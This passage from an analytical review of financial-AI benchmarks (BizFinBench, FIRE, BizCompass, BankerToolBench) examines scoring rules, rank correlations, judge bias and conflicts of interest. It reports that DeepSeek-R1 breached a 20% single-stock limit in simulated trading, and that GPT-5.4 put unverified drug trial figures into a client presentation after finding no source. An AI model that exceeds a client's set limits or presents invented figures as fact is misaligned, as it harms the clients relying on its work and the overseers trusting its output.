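A model can also lose marks because the official answer is doubtful. One question is about the annual growth rate of the net profit of CSI Solar, a solar-panel maker, over "the three years from 2022 to 2024". Profit was 35 million yuan in 2021, 2,157 million in 2022 and 2,247 million in 2024. The official answer is 3.005, or 300.5% a year, which is correct only if growth starts from 2021:

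(2,247 ÷ 35)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 3.0

Starting from 2022 and counting two years of growth gives about 2.1% a year. Both readings are defensible, but an investor who heard only the first figure would be badly misled, because profit grew by just 4% between 2022 and 2024. A careful analyst would mention the unusually poor result in 2021, but the answer format doesn't allow that.

The units also vary. The answer for CSI Solar is a decimal, while the answer to a similar question about an expressway company is 41.5977, which only makes sense as a percentage. GPT-5 scored close to 90% on calculation, so the best models handled such inconsistencies most of the time.

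Questions about causes raise the same doubts as the Tesla one. Shares in Insta360, which makes cameras, surged on 1 July 2025. The official answer lists the company's market share, its overseas sales and a planned research centre as causes, but the newest dated item among them was 25 days old. A model instead attributed the surge to a rally in semiconductor shares a few days earlier and rejected the market-share item as old news. The researchers marked this wrong because Insta360 doesn't make semiconductors. Their objection is reasonable, but the model was also right that old facts are a weak explanation for a sudden jump.

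The review standards, which Guo and colleagues keep private, matter most when experts have to weigh one fact against another. In one question, the model had to rank four companies by financial strength. Company C made a profit of 57 million yuan, but its profit had fallen by a quarter and its operations used more cash than they brought in. Company D made only 23 million yuan on almost twice the revenue, but its profit had grown and its operations brought in 307 million yuan in cash. The model ranked C above D, the reverse of the official answer.

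The question requires an assessment of current performance, future growth and the quality of assets and earnings, but gives no weights for them. The model made up its own weights of 40%, 30% and 30%. If the reviewers followed an unpublished rule, the model had no access to it. The two experts agreed with the official rankings 96% of the time, which suggests that professionals share some convention. Without the standards, outsiders can't tell whether that convention is common to all analysts or particular to one firm.

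### Scores that collapse when models show their reasoning

Guo and colleagues also ran the tests with instructions to reason step by step. Most models did worse, some of them dramatically. The averages below cover all nine tasks and are calculated from the task scores in the January release. (The release's own averages for step-by-step reasoning leave out the ranking of companies, so they aren't comparable with its averages for direct answers.)

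| Model | Average, direct | Average, step by step | Closing prices, direct | Closing prices, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5 | 54.7 | 32.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 61.3 | 55.9 | 34.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.3 | 49.3 | 36.9 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.8 | 50.5 | 32.8 | 33.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.5 | 17.5 | 29.1 | 1.6 |

Gemini 3 did nearly forty times worse at predicting prices when told to reason step by step. The researchers conclude that such reasoning exposes weaknesses in most models' logic, but the reasoning itself is unlikely to have caused so large a drop. The standard prompt for that task requires exactly two lines and forbids any explanation, so a model also told to explain itself may have produced an answer that the grading program couldn't read.

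Claude Sonnet 4's scores fit this explanation. They fell by at least half on eight tasks but rose slightly, from 47.7 to 48.3, on ranking companies. The standard prompt for the ranking task already asks for an analysis and has the model mark its final answer separately, so extra reasoning would not lower the score.

Two of the paper's examples raise further doubts. In one, the researchers say Claude invented two news items, numbers 10 and 11, but both appear in the question as printed. In the other, Claude's answer discusses Cotti Coffee, which is unrelated to the question shown but is the subject of another question in the benchmark. A program may have paired the answer with the wrong question. Claude may also have made real errors, but its average of 17.5 is poor evidence of how well it reasons about finance.

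Direct answers had similar problems. Grok 4 scored 4.7% on "what if" calculations. In the published example, it found the right figures and calculated correctly, then put a different number in the answer field. This failure would matter to a company that feeds a model's answers straight into its software, though an investor reading the explanation would have got the right number.

### Trading with simulated money

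In the live portfolio task, each model manages a simulated account of $10,000. It can buy or sell shares once an hour while the US market is open, and it may hold up to ten stocks. It can also look up market data, search the news and run calculations. The simulation includes fees, delays and the small price changes that can occur before a trade goes through.

The January release covers 19 November to 24 December 2025. Drawdown is the largest fall in the account's value from a peak to a later low.

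| Account | Return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | +13.5% | 8% |
| Qwen3-Max | +8.4% | 10% |
| Grok 4 | +8.0% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 | +5.9% | 6% |
| SPY, a fund that tracks large US companies | +4.7% | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.1% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | −0.9% | 6% |

Guo and colleagues praised DeepSeek-R1's "superior risk-reward balancing capability". When they later extended the test to 30 March 2026, its return rose to 47%, but with a drawdown of 53%, a loss that takes a 113% gain to recover. Few clients would call that a good balance of risk and reward, and some simple strategies did better over the same period. The documentation for their public data gives only the January figures, so a reader who relies on it would think DeepSeek-R1 earned its returns at little risk.

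A screenshot of the account from 30 December shows that the early profit came from one stock, the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch. Its shares had gained $1,958, while DeepSeek-R1's other purchases had lost money overall, leaving a total gain of $1,362. The Abercrombie shares made up 44% of the account, although the instructions limited any single stock to less than 20%. A fund manager who broke a client's limit like this could be in trouble even if the trade made money, but the return doesn't reflect the breach.

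Luck alone could explain the January ranking. Suppose six managers with no skill run independent portfolios, each with a standard deviation in returns of 20% a year. Over the task's 25 trading days, the standard deviation would be 20% × √(25/252), or about 6.3%. On average, the best of the six would finish about 1.27 standard deviations, or eight points, above the group's mean. DeepSeek-R1 finished 7.6 points above the mean of the six models. A portfolio with almost half its money in one clothing company would vary much more than 20% a year, so an even larger lead could be luck.

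Many runs over different periods, including falling markets, would be better evidence. Running each model several times over the same weeks would also show how much its results vary by chance. Live tasks, like newly set exams, have answers that models can't have seen in training, but this advantage is brief. The files Guo and colleagues released include the closing-price questions, and the answers are now in any price history.

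### What survives of the user's question

Real queries show what people want from a financial assistant, which exam writers can only guess. Few exam writers would think to test whether a model can tell that an investor is panicking, but this ability is useful in an app that answers nervous people. Real queries also contain problems that exam writers usually avoid, such as missing dates, typing errors and news about the wrong company.

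Yet filtering removes much of the messiness of users' questions before the test. GPT-4o removed incomplete queries from the first version, although an assistant has to respond to those too, perhaps by asking what the user meant. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that grouping queries by similarity may exclude unusual ones. If experts disagree on a question, it is either revised until they agree or dropped, so the benchmark can't test whether a model recognises that a question has no settled answer.

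The rewriting can also change what a task tests. In version 2's conversation task, the model reads several finished, real exchanges between users and the app's assistant, then matches each statement in a numbered list to the exchange it came from. This requires close reading of long texts, which GPT-5 does well. A high score doesn't show that the model would remember, four questions later, that a user wanted to exclude companies worth more than 20 billion yuan.

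Some questions hardly look like user queries. In one, the model must put in order the effects of a "Global Financial Governance Initiative" by an International Financial Stability Council, which appears to be invented. Another gives a hypothetical rise in cash flow and specifies the end year and number of years for the growth calculation. Guo and colleagues say that all the data comes from real platforms, but queries from user logs can end up resembling exam questions.

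The results are most useful to companies that run a similar app. They show which models can pick relevant news from a long list or calculate a ratio from a cluttered table, unless the output format caused a low score. They are much less informative about other financial work. Lu and colleagues note that the first version hardly covers complex derivatives, risk modelling or decisions that take many steps, and private investors seldom ask an app for those.

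Neither version uses feedback from users on whether the answers helped, which only they can provide. Three experts agreed on which news items explained the rise in Tesla's stock, but the user who asked about it may have wanted to know whether to sell.

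## The same models on exams and on business scenarios

Separate benchmarks can't show whether exam scores predict performance on business tasks, because their models, dates and graders differ. In *Financial Intelligence and Reasoning Evaluation* (February 2026), Zhang, Wu and colleagues gave the same 14 models both exam questions and business scenarios from a benchmark called FIRE. The models that did better on the exams mostly did better on the business scenarios too, although the researchers concluded that success on exams doesn't carry over to real financial work.

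### Fourteen exams and a grid of business tasks

The exam half of FIRE has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 professional qualifications. Five are international, including the CFA and the Financial Risk Manager (FRM) exam. The other nine are Chinese and range from licences for selling funds or futures to exams for actuaries and public accountants. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero.

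The scenario half has 3,000 questions. The researchers decided what these should cover by drawing up a grid of 17 lines of business in eight sectors, such as banking, insurance and trusts. Each line has four functions: analysis and decisions, products and marketing, service and operations, and risk and compliance. For property insurance, the four cells include analysing risk factors, drafting policies, handling online claims and catching fraudulent ones. The grid keeps the benchmark from being mostly about shares, as tests based on a stock-market app tend to be. But the paper gives scores only by sector, so it doesn't show whether models are better at writing marketing copy than at assessing risk.

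For 1,000 of the scenarios, a program checks the model's response against a fixed answer. The other 2,000 are open-ended, and each has its own rubric for awarding one to five marks. Several language models drafted each rubric, another model merged the drafts, and experts corrected the result. Annotators then tried each rubric on sample answers, and the team revised any that produced conflicting marks.

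A model judge applies these rubrics. The researchers made it by training Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on marks from human annotators, who also gave a one-sentence reason for each mark. They tested it on 330 answers that the annotators had agreed on. On average, its marks differed from the humans' by 0.755, compared with 0.814 for Gemini 3 Pro, the best of nine general models. The training helped, but that is still a large error on a five-point scale, and the judge probably does worse on answers that human experts disagree about.

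### Why the drop in points proves little

The table gives the models' average scores on each half, in per cent, with ranks in brackets. All these models date from 2025 or early 2026, and most have successors.

| Model | Exams | Scenarios | Difference in rank (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XuanYuan 4.0 | 92.15 (1) | 79.08 (1) | 0 | 0 |
| Doubao Seed-1.6 | 91.78 (2) | 77.15 (3) | −1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 91.43 (3) | 75.72 (5) | −2 | 4 |
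| Seed-OSS-36B | 87.55 (4) | 76.34 (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.31 (5) | 74.35 (7) | −2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86.10 (6) | 75.65 (6) | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 85.95 (7) | 74.19 (8) | −1 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | 85.88 (8) | 73.52 (10) | −2 | 4 |
| Dianjin-R1 | 84.13 (9) | 65.24 (13) | −4 | 16 |
| GPT 5.2 | 83.00 (10) | 77.46 (2) | 8 | 64 |
| GLM 4.6 | 81.70 (11) | 73.91 (9) | 2 | 4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 79.01 (12) | 70.22 (12) | 0 | 0 |
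| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.94 (13) | 71.95 (11) | 2 | 4 |
| XuanYuan-FinX1 | 60.10 (14) | 64.90 (14) | 0 | 0 |

Twelve of the 14 models scored lower on the scenarios than on the exams, and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored almost 16 points lower. Zhang and colleagues call this a "significant performance decoupling" and attribute it to the models' inability to turn theory into practice. But the exams and scenarios use different scales, so the difference between a model's two scores is hard to interpret.

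The paper doesn't explain how marks from one to five become percentages, but the printed scores suggest that one mark counts as 0%, two as 25%, three as 50%, four as 75% and five as 100%. Most of the 14 scores for fund management are exact multiples of 1/284, which is what 71 questions would produce on this scale. A model that earned four marks out of five on every open question would then score 75% on them, so an exam score of 91% and a scenario score of 76% could both be good results.

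A scoring rule can move a result by more than 16 points. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) had models answer 615 questions about business-school cases and scored every answer in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 88.4% when each satisfied criterion earned partial credit, but 49.6% when an answer had to satisfy every criterion to earn any. The answers were the same, so the entire difference of almost 39 points came from the scoring rule.

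FIRE would need human scores to show a gap in skill, but it reports none for either the exams or the scenarios. If working bankers scored 80% on the exams and 95% on the scenarios, a model with the opposite pattern would clearly have trouble applying its knowledge. The second version of BizFinBench does include a human comparison, though with only two experts.

### Working out the rank correlation

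Comparing ranks avoids the problem of scale, because a model's rank doesn't depend on how marks are converted to percentages in each half. Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) is 1 when the two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

The calculation takes three steps:

1. Subtract each model's scenario rank from its exam rank to get d. For GPT 5.2, this is 10 − 2 = 8.
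2. Square the differences and add them up, which gives 102.
3. Put the total into the formula, where n is the number of models:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 102) ÷ (14 × 195) = 1 − 612 ÷ 2,730 ≈ 0.78

Exam scores predict the models' order on the scenarios fairly well (ρ = 0.78). If the two kinds of performance had decoupled, ρ would be near zero. In 76 of the 91 possible pairs among the fourteen models, the model with the higher exam score also did better on the scenarios.

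The exams reliably identify the weakest models but are less helpful for choosing among good ones. For the 11 models with exam averages above 80%, the correlation between exam and scenario scores falls to 0.61. A company that used the exams to choose between GPT 5.2 and Qwen3 Max would have picked the one that does worse on the scenarios.

Legal benchmarks show a similar pattern. *LegalScope* (2026) compares 28 groups of models on law exams and real cases, and finds a rank correlation of 0.71 between exam scores and scores on Chinese cases. The average score was 72.6 on exams and 73.0 on cases. These two averages may again use scales that aren't comparable, so the lack of a drop doesn't prove that models apply law better than finance.

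The correlation in FIRE between exam and scenario scores could also come partly from the third of the scenarios that have fixed answers. If these resemble exam questions, they would raise the correlation. The paper doesn't report fixed-answer and open-ended scores separately, so readers can't check whether exam scores predict performance on both types equally well.

### GPT 5.2 and Dianjin-R1

GPT 5.2 accounts for 64 of the 102 points in the sum of squares. Without it, the correlation among the other 13 models is 0.94. GPT 5.2's low exam rank seems to come largely from questions about Chinese rules. It ranked fourth on the CFA questions and third on the FRM questions, but tenth on the exam for Chinese public accountants. GPT-OSS-120B, from the same developer, scored 85.8% on the CFA questions and only 54.9% on the Chinese accountancy exam. But GPT 5.2 also ranked only eighth on the international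 exam for internal auditors, so Chinese rules can't be the whole explanation.

By contrast, Dianjin-R1, a model specialised in finance, dropped from ninth on the exams to thirteenth on the business scenarios, and its score fell by 19 points, the most of any model. It scored about 90% on the Chinese fund and securities licence exams but ranked thirteenth on the CFA questions, as it did on the scenarios.

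Using only the CFA questions for the exam half therefore shrinks both exceptions and raises the correlation with the scenarios to 0.88. With 14 exams to choose from, one was likely to fit well by chance, and the FRM questions give a correlation of only 0.81. But the choice of exam clearly matters, because an average dominated by national licences partly measures how much local regulation a model has memorised. That knowledge is much more useful for a compliance desk in Shanghai than for valuing a company.

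### When the developer of the winning model writes the test

XuanYuan 4.0 came first on both halves of FIRE. Its developer, the Chinese internet-finance company Du Xiaoman, wrote FIRE with finance researchers at Tsinghua and Renmin universities. Zhang and colleagues also trained the judge, using rewritten versions of FIRE's own questions and rubrics. The paper discloses who built XuanYuan 4.0 but doesn't discuss the conflict of interest.

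XuanYuan 4.0 could have had an advantage on FIRE without any dishonesty. Du Xiaoman trained the model on scenarios from its internal business, and FIRE's scenarios also come from practical business operations. Even if the two share no questions, the model may have been trained on the same kinds of request, written in the same house style. The paper doesn't report a check for overlap.

The judge could also favour the style of answer that people at the company like. XuanYuan 4.0 beat GPT 5.2 by 1.6 points on the scenarios. If every question counts equally, a bias towards XuanYuan 4.0 of about a tenth of a mark per open answer would be enough to produce that lead. Random errors of 0.755 marks would mostly cancel out over 2,000 answers, but a consistent preference would not. Other benchmarks have tested for this by having a second judge regrade the answers, as Sakana AI did for the Japanese licensing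 exams.

The overall ranking also depends on how many questions come from each sector. GPT 5.2 scored higher than XuanYuan 4.0 in five of the eight sectors: insurance, securities, funds, futures and trusts. If each sector counted equally, GPT 5.2 would have finished just ahead, by 78.5% to 78.3%. Judging by the printed scores, though, there are only about 71 questions on funds and 34 on trusts. XuanYuan 4.0 had its biggest lead over GPT 5.2 in financial technology, Du Xiaoman's industry, at 73.2% to 60.7%.

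The result may still be correct. XuanYuan-FinX1, an earlier model in the same series, came last on both halves, which would be unlikely if the judge favoured everything from Du Xiaoman. Seed-OSS-36B, which shares a base model with XuanYuan 4.0, came fourth on both halves without the extra financial training, so first place after that training is quite plausible. The researchers have released the questions and the evaluation code, so a rival could repeat the test with a different judge.

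The conflict affects the correlation less than the ranking, since a bias towards one model can't create agreement among the others. But each XuanYuan model has the same rank on both halves, and leaving the two out lowers the correlation from 0.78 to 0.64.

#### Disclosure and checks

Conflicts like this are common in finance because the companies with realistic tasks often sell AI systems. Rogo, which created *BigFinanceBench*, is one example. In the best-known recent case, from mathematics, OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds that OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal.

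All the researchers behind *IBIB* (2026), a ranking of 11 enterprise AI systems, work for a company that sells such systems and competes with several of those ranked. They disclose this prominently and treat the conflict as central to interpreting the results. The disclosure lets readers decide how sceptical to be, but the conflict can still bias the scores.

*SemVerBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of the rules for software version numbers, used questions proposed by models from several companies and compared each model's accuracy on its own family's questions with its accuracy on the rest. No model did significantly better on its own family's questions, and Gemini did 14 points worse. With only 60 questions per family, the check could miss a modest advantage, since even one model's ten-point lead wasn't statistically significant. FIRE's researchers could run a similar check by having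 a bank with no stake in XuanYuan write a few hundred scenarios.

### Academic knowledge and three business roles

*BizCompass* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also tests knowledge and application together, but divides them differently. Its 6,406 knowledge questions come from academic journals in finance, economics, statistics and operations management. Its 8,449 application questions imitate the work of an analyst, a trader or a consultant. The researchers tested 23 models, all now old, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

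Knowledge scores predicted performance on analytical and quantitative tasks fairly closely, but were less predictive for consulting tasks and those that depend on interpreting text. Performance on risk-management exam questions and portfolio tasks for analysts was more closely related to knowledge of statistics and operations management than to knowledge of finance. A bank that tested a model only on finance theory could therefore miss the knowledge that matters most for managing risk.

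Llama 3 8B, a small model, got 38.9% of the single-answer finance questions right, compared with 91.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also trailed on FinQA, a set of calculations from earnings reports, by 32.8% to 65.6%. But it was better at predicting stock movements, by 58.4% to 48.4%. Across all 23 models, the rank correlation between the finance questions and stock prediction is −0.27. Only Grok 4 scored above 60% on stock prediction, so the ranking on that task is probably mostly noise. No knowledge test could predict such a ranking, and the negative correlation doesn't mean that knowledge hurts.

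Another low correlation may come from how the models answered. The consultant's fraud-detection task reuses a data set from Taiwan. Four quite different models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 8B, all scored exactly 3.6% on it, most likely because each model gave the same answer to every case. If the choice was yes or no, always giving the opposite answer would have scored 96.4%. The best result, 80.8%, came from a model with only seven billion parameters. That model probably didn't know more about fraud than GPT-5, which scored 40.2%.

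Much of the application half also comes from older benchmarks, such as FinQA, which is classed here as an analyst's work. A close relationship found between knowledge and application may therefore be only a relationship between two kinds of test question. However, Hao and colleagues consulted more than ten financial institutions about which tasks matter, and 30 practitioners reviewed the application questions for realism.

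#### Raising the exam score by training

A correlation across models doesn't show that training a model to pass exams would improve its performance on other tasks. Hao and colleagues tested part of this question by training Llama 3 8B on a public set of 177,000 finance examples. The open-question scores are averages out of five.

| Finance questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
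| One correct option | 38.9% | 51.2% |
| Several correct options | 14.6% | 27.0% |
| Open questions with tables | 3.24 | 3.28 |
| Other open questions | 2.77 | 2.79 |

Multiple-choice scores rose by about 12 points, while answers to open questions barely improved. A larger set of 500,000 examples made the model slightly worse on all four types. These questions all belong to the knowledge half, so the experiment didn't test business tasks directly. But if the gains barely carry over to open questions on the same subject, they are unlikely to carry over to business tasks such as work on a client's portfolio.

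An exam score predicts scenario performance better when the model hasn't been trained for the exam. Among general models, a high score usually comes with broad ability, which also helps with scenarios. A developer who trains a small model on exam questions can raise the score without adding much of that ability. Dianjin-R1's results would fit this explanation, though FIRE doesn't test it.

### Predicting bank work from general benchmarks

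Some banks would like to predict a model's usefulness from public scores instead of running new tests. Blair Hudson of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia developed a method for this in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). He assigned 452 benchmarks to 41 work activities, such as "Getting Information", from a US government catalogue of occupations. He then linked the activities to 38 areas of banking, including payments, investment management and compliance. The data covers 288 models up to June 2026.

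The method treats each benchmark as a set of matches in which the model with the higher score beats the other. As in chess, a win raises a model's rating by more if its opponent had the higher rating. Each benchmark also has a weight:

weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination is how widely the top ten scores are spread, coverage is the share of recent models with a score, and recency is how new those models are. Each runs from 0 to 1. A benchmark that separates the best models well (0.9) but has few scores (0.2), mostly from older models (0.3), gets a weight of 0.054. If two models have equal ratings, a win on that benchmark adds less than one point to the winner's rating, compared with 16 points at full weight.

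This formula discounts specialised tests as well as saturated ones. A new compliance test that closely matches a bank's real work would get little weight until many developers had reported scores on it. Hudson acknowledges this and calls the ratings for areas such as finance and compliance a weak signal.

The link between the benchmarks and banking is often very loose. The ratings for wholesale trading and for trade banking are both based on a single activity, "Analyzing Data or Information", so a model must get the same rating for both. That activity draws on 87 benchmarks, only four of which are specifically about finance. The others include maths olympiads and a test of physical common sense. Seventeen of the 41 activities, including coaching staff and negotiating, have no benchmarks.

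Hudson found that changing the weights hardly alters the rankings, with correlations above 0.90 between versions. But a stable ranking can still be a poor guide to which model should handle payments, and he didn't compare the ratings with performance on bank work. He recommends using them only to draw up a shortlist before a bank runs its own tests.

Two other studies compared general benchmarks with applied results. In one, Hao and colleagues found that models with higher scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, generally did better on business applications, but only up to a SWE-bench score of about 60%. Above that, better programming made little difference. Skill at competition maths was only weakly related to business performance.

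*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested how well models could predict which ventures would raise the most money, before the outcomes were known. It also examined whether scores on three general benchmarks could explain which models predicted best. Only scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, were significantly related to success. Scores on a test of broad factual knowledge and a test of programming were not. A Humanity's Last Exam score one standard deviation higher went with a correlation between predictions and outcomes about 0.15 higher. Fundraising is only one outcome, and investors can be wrong about which ventures are good, but the result suggests that hard reasoning questions may be a better guide to this kind of judgement than a broad quiz.

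## Investment banking assignments graded as finished work

The most direct test of whether a model can do bank work is to give it a banker's assignment and grade the files it produces. *BankerToolBench* (April 2026) does this with the work of junior investment bankers. Its researchers come from McGill University and Handshake AI, a company that places experts in AI laboratories to help train and evaluate models, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*. The best model tested, GPT-5.4, met more than half of the grading criteria, but bankers rated none of the outputs as ready to send.

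### A hundred tasks for junior bankers

The researchers consulted 502 current and former investment bankers. Of these, 172 spent more than 5,700 hours writing and reviewing the tasks, and the other 330 answered surveys or gave interviews. In one survey, bankers rated how often junior staff do each kind of work and how long it takes, and the researchers used these ratings to set the mix of tasks. The 100 tasks include 18 discounted cash flow analyses, which value a company by the cash it is expected to generate, and eight pitchbooks, the slide decks that banks use to win clients.

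Each task took a banker five hours on average and 21 at most. It begins with a request like one a senior banker would send a junior, with slightly more explanation of the conventions to follow. The model gets files from a data room, along with three tools that supply market data, US company filings, and company profiles and logos. It has no web access, and the data stops at the date of the task. A model valuing Uber as of December 2024 therefore can't look up what happened to the company afterward, though its training data may include this.

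The model must produce deliverables, the finished files a worker hands over. These include Excel workbooks in 86 tasks, PDFs in 57, PowerPoint decks in 51 and a Word document in only one. In 36 tasks the model must deliver a workbook, a deck and a PDF, and the figures in all three must match.

### The weighted score

At least four bankers worked on each task: an author, a reviewer and two final reviewers, either of whom could send it back. Their rubrics average 150 pass-or-fail criteria per task. A criterion has a weight of 1 if it is nice to have, 3 if minor, 5 if major and 10 if critical. The score for a task is:

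Score = 100 × Σ(wᵢ × pᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and pᵢ is 1 if the deliverable meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A model's overall score is the average of its scores on the 100 tasks.

A workbook can score high despite a critical failure. Suppose two language models each submit a workbook for a merger model, to be graded on a small rubric of 32 criteria.

| Weight of criterion | Number | Points available | Workbook A | Workbook B |
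|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (10) | 4 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Major (5) | 8 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Minor (3) | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Nice to have (1) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 120 | 110 | 110 |

Both workbooks score 100 × 110 ÷ 120 = 91.7. Workbook B has ten cosmetic faults that an assistant could fix in an hour. Workbook A looks perfect, but its balance sheet doesn't balance, so nobody can rely on its results until someone finds out why.

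### Four standards, four results

The researchers applied several standards of success, and GPT-5.4's results range from 58% to zero.

| Standard | Who applied it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted share of criteria met | Model judge | 58.1% |
| Tasks with a score above the "acceptable" threshold of 80 | Model judge | 16% |
| Tasks with every critical criterion met | Model judge | 2% |
| Outputs rated "sendable as-is" | Bankers | 0% |

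The first figure is the highest because it gives partial credit, like the rubric scores for questions about company filings.

To set the threshold for the second, the researchers had 21 bankers rate outputs from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on a five-point scale, from unusable to sendable as-is. They counted the top two ratings as acceptable, so an acceptable output could still need light edits. A cutoff score of 80 best predicted which outputs the bankers rated acceptable.

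The 16% isn't an estimate of how many outputs bankers would accept, because outputs above the threshold were only more likely than the rest to be rated acceptable (3.35 times as likely). If bankers accepted 10% of the low-scoring outputs, for example, they would accept about a third of the high-scoring ones. The threshold predicted a banker's rating almost as well as another banker's rating did (3.68 times as likely), so much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement among bankers.

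The third standard is much stricter because a single critical failure means missing it. If a task had 20 critical criteria and a model had an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 80% per criterion, that drops to about 1%. A model can therefore meet most of the critical criteria and still almost never deliver a file without a serious error.

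Mistakes by the judge also add up under this standard. In a check against bankers, the judge wrongly failed 3.6% of the technical criteria that a deliverable had met. At that rate, a flawless file with 20 such criteria would have only a 48% chance of avoiding a false critical failure. The true share of files without critical failures may therefore be somewhat higher than 2%, though still very low.

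The zero comes from 172 ratings of the two models' outputs. Even if the ratings were independent, a true success rate of 1% would produce no successes about 18% of the time in a sample that small. A bigger problem is that the researchers don't report how bankers would rate a junior colleague's first draft. Senior bankers routinely send drafts back with comments, so they might also rate few human drafts as ready to send. According to The Decoder, more than half of the bankers would use the models' output as a starting point, so output that isn't ready to send can still save time.

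The researchers ran every task three times, and GPT-5.4 scored above the threshold in all three runs on 13% of tasks. If its successes were randomly spread across the tasks, that figure would be about 0.4% (0.16³). The model can evidently do a few tasks fairly reliably and most hardly at all. This is better for a bank than random success, because the bank can find out which tasks to give the model.

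### Checking the judge

The model judge opens each file, inspects formulas and runs code to check whether the work meets the criteria, which costs about $0.50 per task. To test the judge's accuracy, two bankers independently graded 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge agreed with the final grades on 88.2% of criteria, while the two bankers agreed with each other on 84.6%.

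That comparison slightly favours the judge, because a settled grade contains fewer mistakes than one banker's opinion. The two bankers scored 90.9% and 85.8% against the settled grades, and the judge scored between them. But the bankers also had an advantage, because they had helped determine those grades.

The judge tended to be more lenient than the bankers. It passed 18.6% of the criteria they had failed, but failed only about 7% of those they had passed. The published error rates imply that the judge passed about 62% of the criteria overall and the bankers about 58%. If the gap is the same on the other tasks, a score of 58 would be closer to 54 with bankers as graders. The judge was most lenient about whether a model had followed instructions, where it passed 39.6% of the criteria the bankers had failed.

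The bankers' overall impressions are also an imperfect standard. In blind comparisons between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, bankers who had a preference chose the model with the higher overall score 76% of the time. When the researchers followed up, many bankers admitted forgetting critical checks, such as whether a workbook's key values were formulas. A long rubric is tedious to write, but it catches faults that an expert can miss when skimming a polished file.

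The agent harness made little difference to the scores. Across three open-source harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2 and GPT-5.2 between 54.5 and 56.7. On the Japanese licensing exams, by contrast, changing the harness moved Kimi K2.6's score by about 30 points. The three harnesses in the banking test were general-purpose, and the researchers didn't try the model developers' own, such as Claude Code. The harness had a larger effect on cost, with a GPT-5.2 run averaging $2.32 in one and $1.10 in another.

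### A nearly right answer in a broken workbook

In one task, the model has to build a workbook that shows whether one defence company, Raytheon, would raise its earnings per share by buying another, General Dynamics. The banker who wrote the task found a rise of 14.5%, and GPT-5.4 found 15.2%. GPT-5.4 would probably have picked the right option on a multiple-choice exam, but its workbook scored 54.

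One reason is that GPT-5.4 left out $1,802 million of minority interest, the part of Raytheon's subsidiaries that belongs to outside investors, so the two sides of the balance sheet differed by exactly that amount. It had also typed in Raytheon's net income instead of calculating it with a formula.

Bankers care about formulas because clients change their minds. If the buyer decides to pay 25% above the market price instead of 20%, a workbook built with formulas recalculates everything, while hard-coded (typed-in) values stay the same. In another task, GPT-5.4 had to build a merger model for the software companies Datadog and PagerDuty that compared three ways of paying. It did the merger calculations in a separate program and pasted the results into the spreadsheet. It had written a function for inserting formulas but never used it, and the workbook scored 22.

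Claude Opus 4.6 had this problem throughout the benchmark. Its workbooks looked good, but most of the key values were hard-coded, which lowered its scores on many tasks. The rubric's penalty doesn't depend on how much of a workbook is hard-coded. A single typed-in income figure for Raytheon failed a ten-point criterion, and Claude's valuation of Uber, which contained no formulas, lost the same ten points.

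Other failures were financial. In one merger model, GPT-5.4 added $75 million of cost synergies, the savings expected from combining two companies, to revenue instead of subtracting them from expenses. This overstated the combined company's sales. In a slide deck, a company's revenue was $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next, a discrepancy that would give a client reason to doubt the rest of the work.

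The most dangerous errors are hard to see. A table comparing drugs required trial results for a treatment called eblasakimab. GPT-5.4 noted that it lacked a firm source, searched for company filings and found none, but still put specific, unverified trial figures in the presentation. A banker in a hurry might not check the results of a little-known drug.

The researchers used a language model to find the first clear mistake in each of GPT-5.4's failed attempts and sort these mistakes into types:

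- Faulty code or spreadsheet formulas: 41%
- Errors of reasoning, often from a lack of financial expertise: 27%
- Giving up on finding data: 18%
- Inventing figures: 13%

A low score is therefore only partly evidence of weak financial knowledge. Many of the failures began with technical problems in producing an Office file, which CFA exams don't test.

#### When the rubric requires one banker's forecast

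The tasks leave some assumptions to the model, as real requests do, but a rubric can still require a particular result. The Uber request sets a 12% discount rate and values the company in 2031 at 15 times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). It doesn't set growth rates for revenue or costs. In the banker's version, revenue grows by 7% a year. Claude Opus 4.6 used revenue growth of about 12.5% for 2025 and had costs fall as a share of revenue.

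Claude valued the business at $174.7 billion, compared with the banker's $84.5 billion, and a critical criterion allowed a difference of only 5%. Claude's forecast of 12.5% growth may have been too optimistic, but it was not absurd, since Uber's revenue had grown by 18% in 2024. Unless a file in the data room gave the growth rates, this criterion tests whether the model happened to agree with one banker's forecast.

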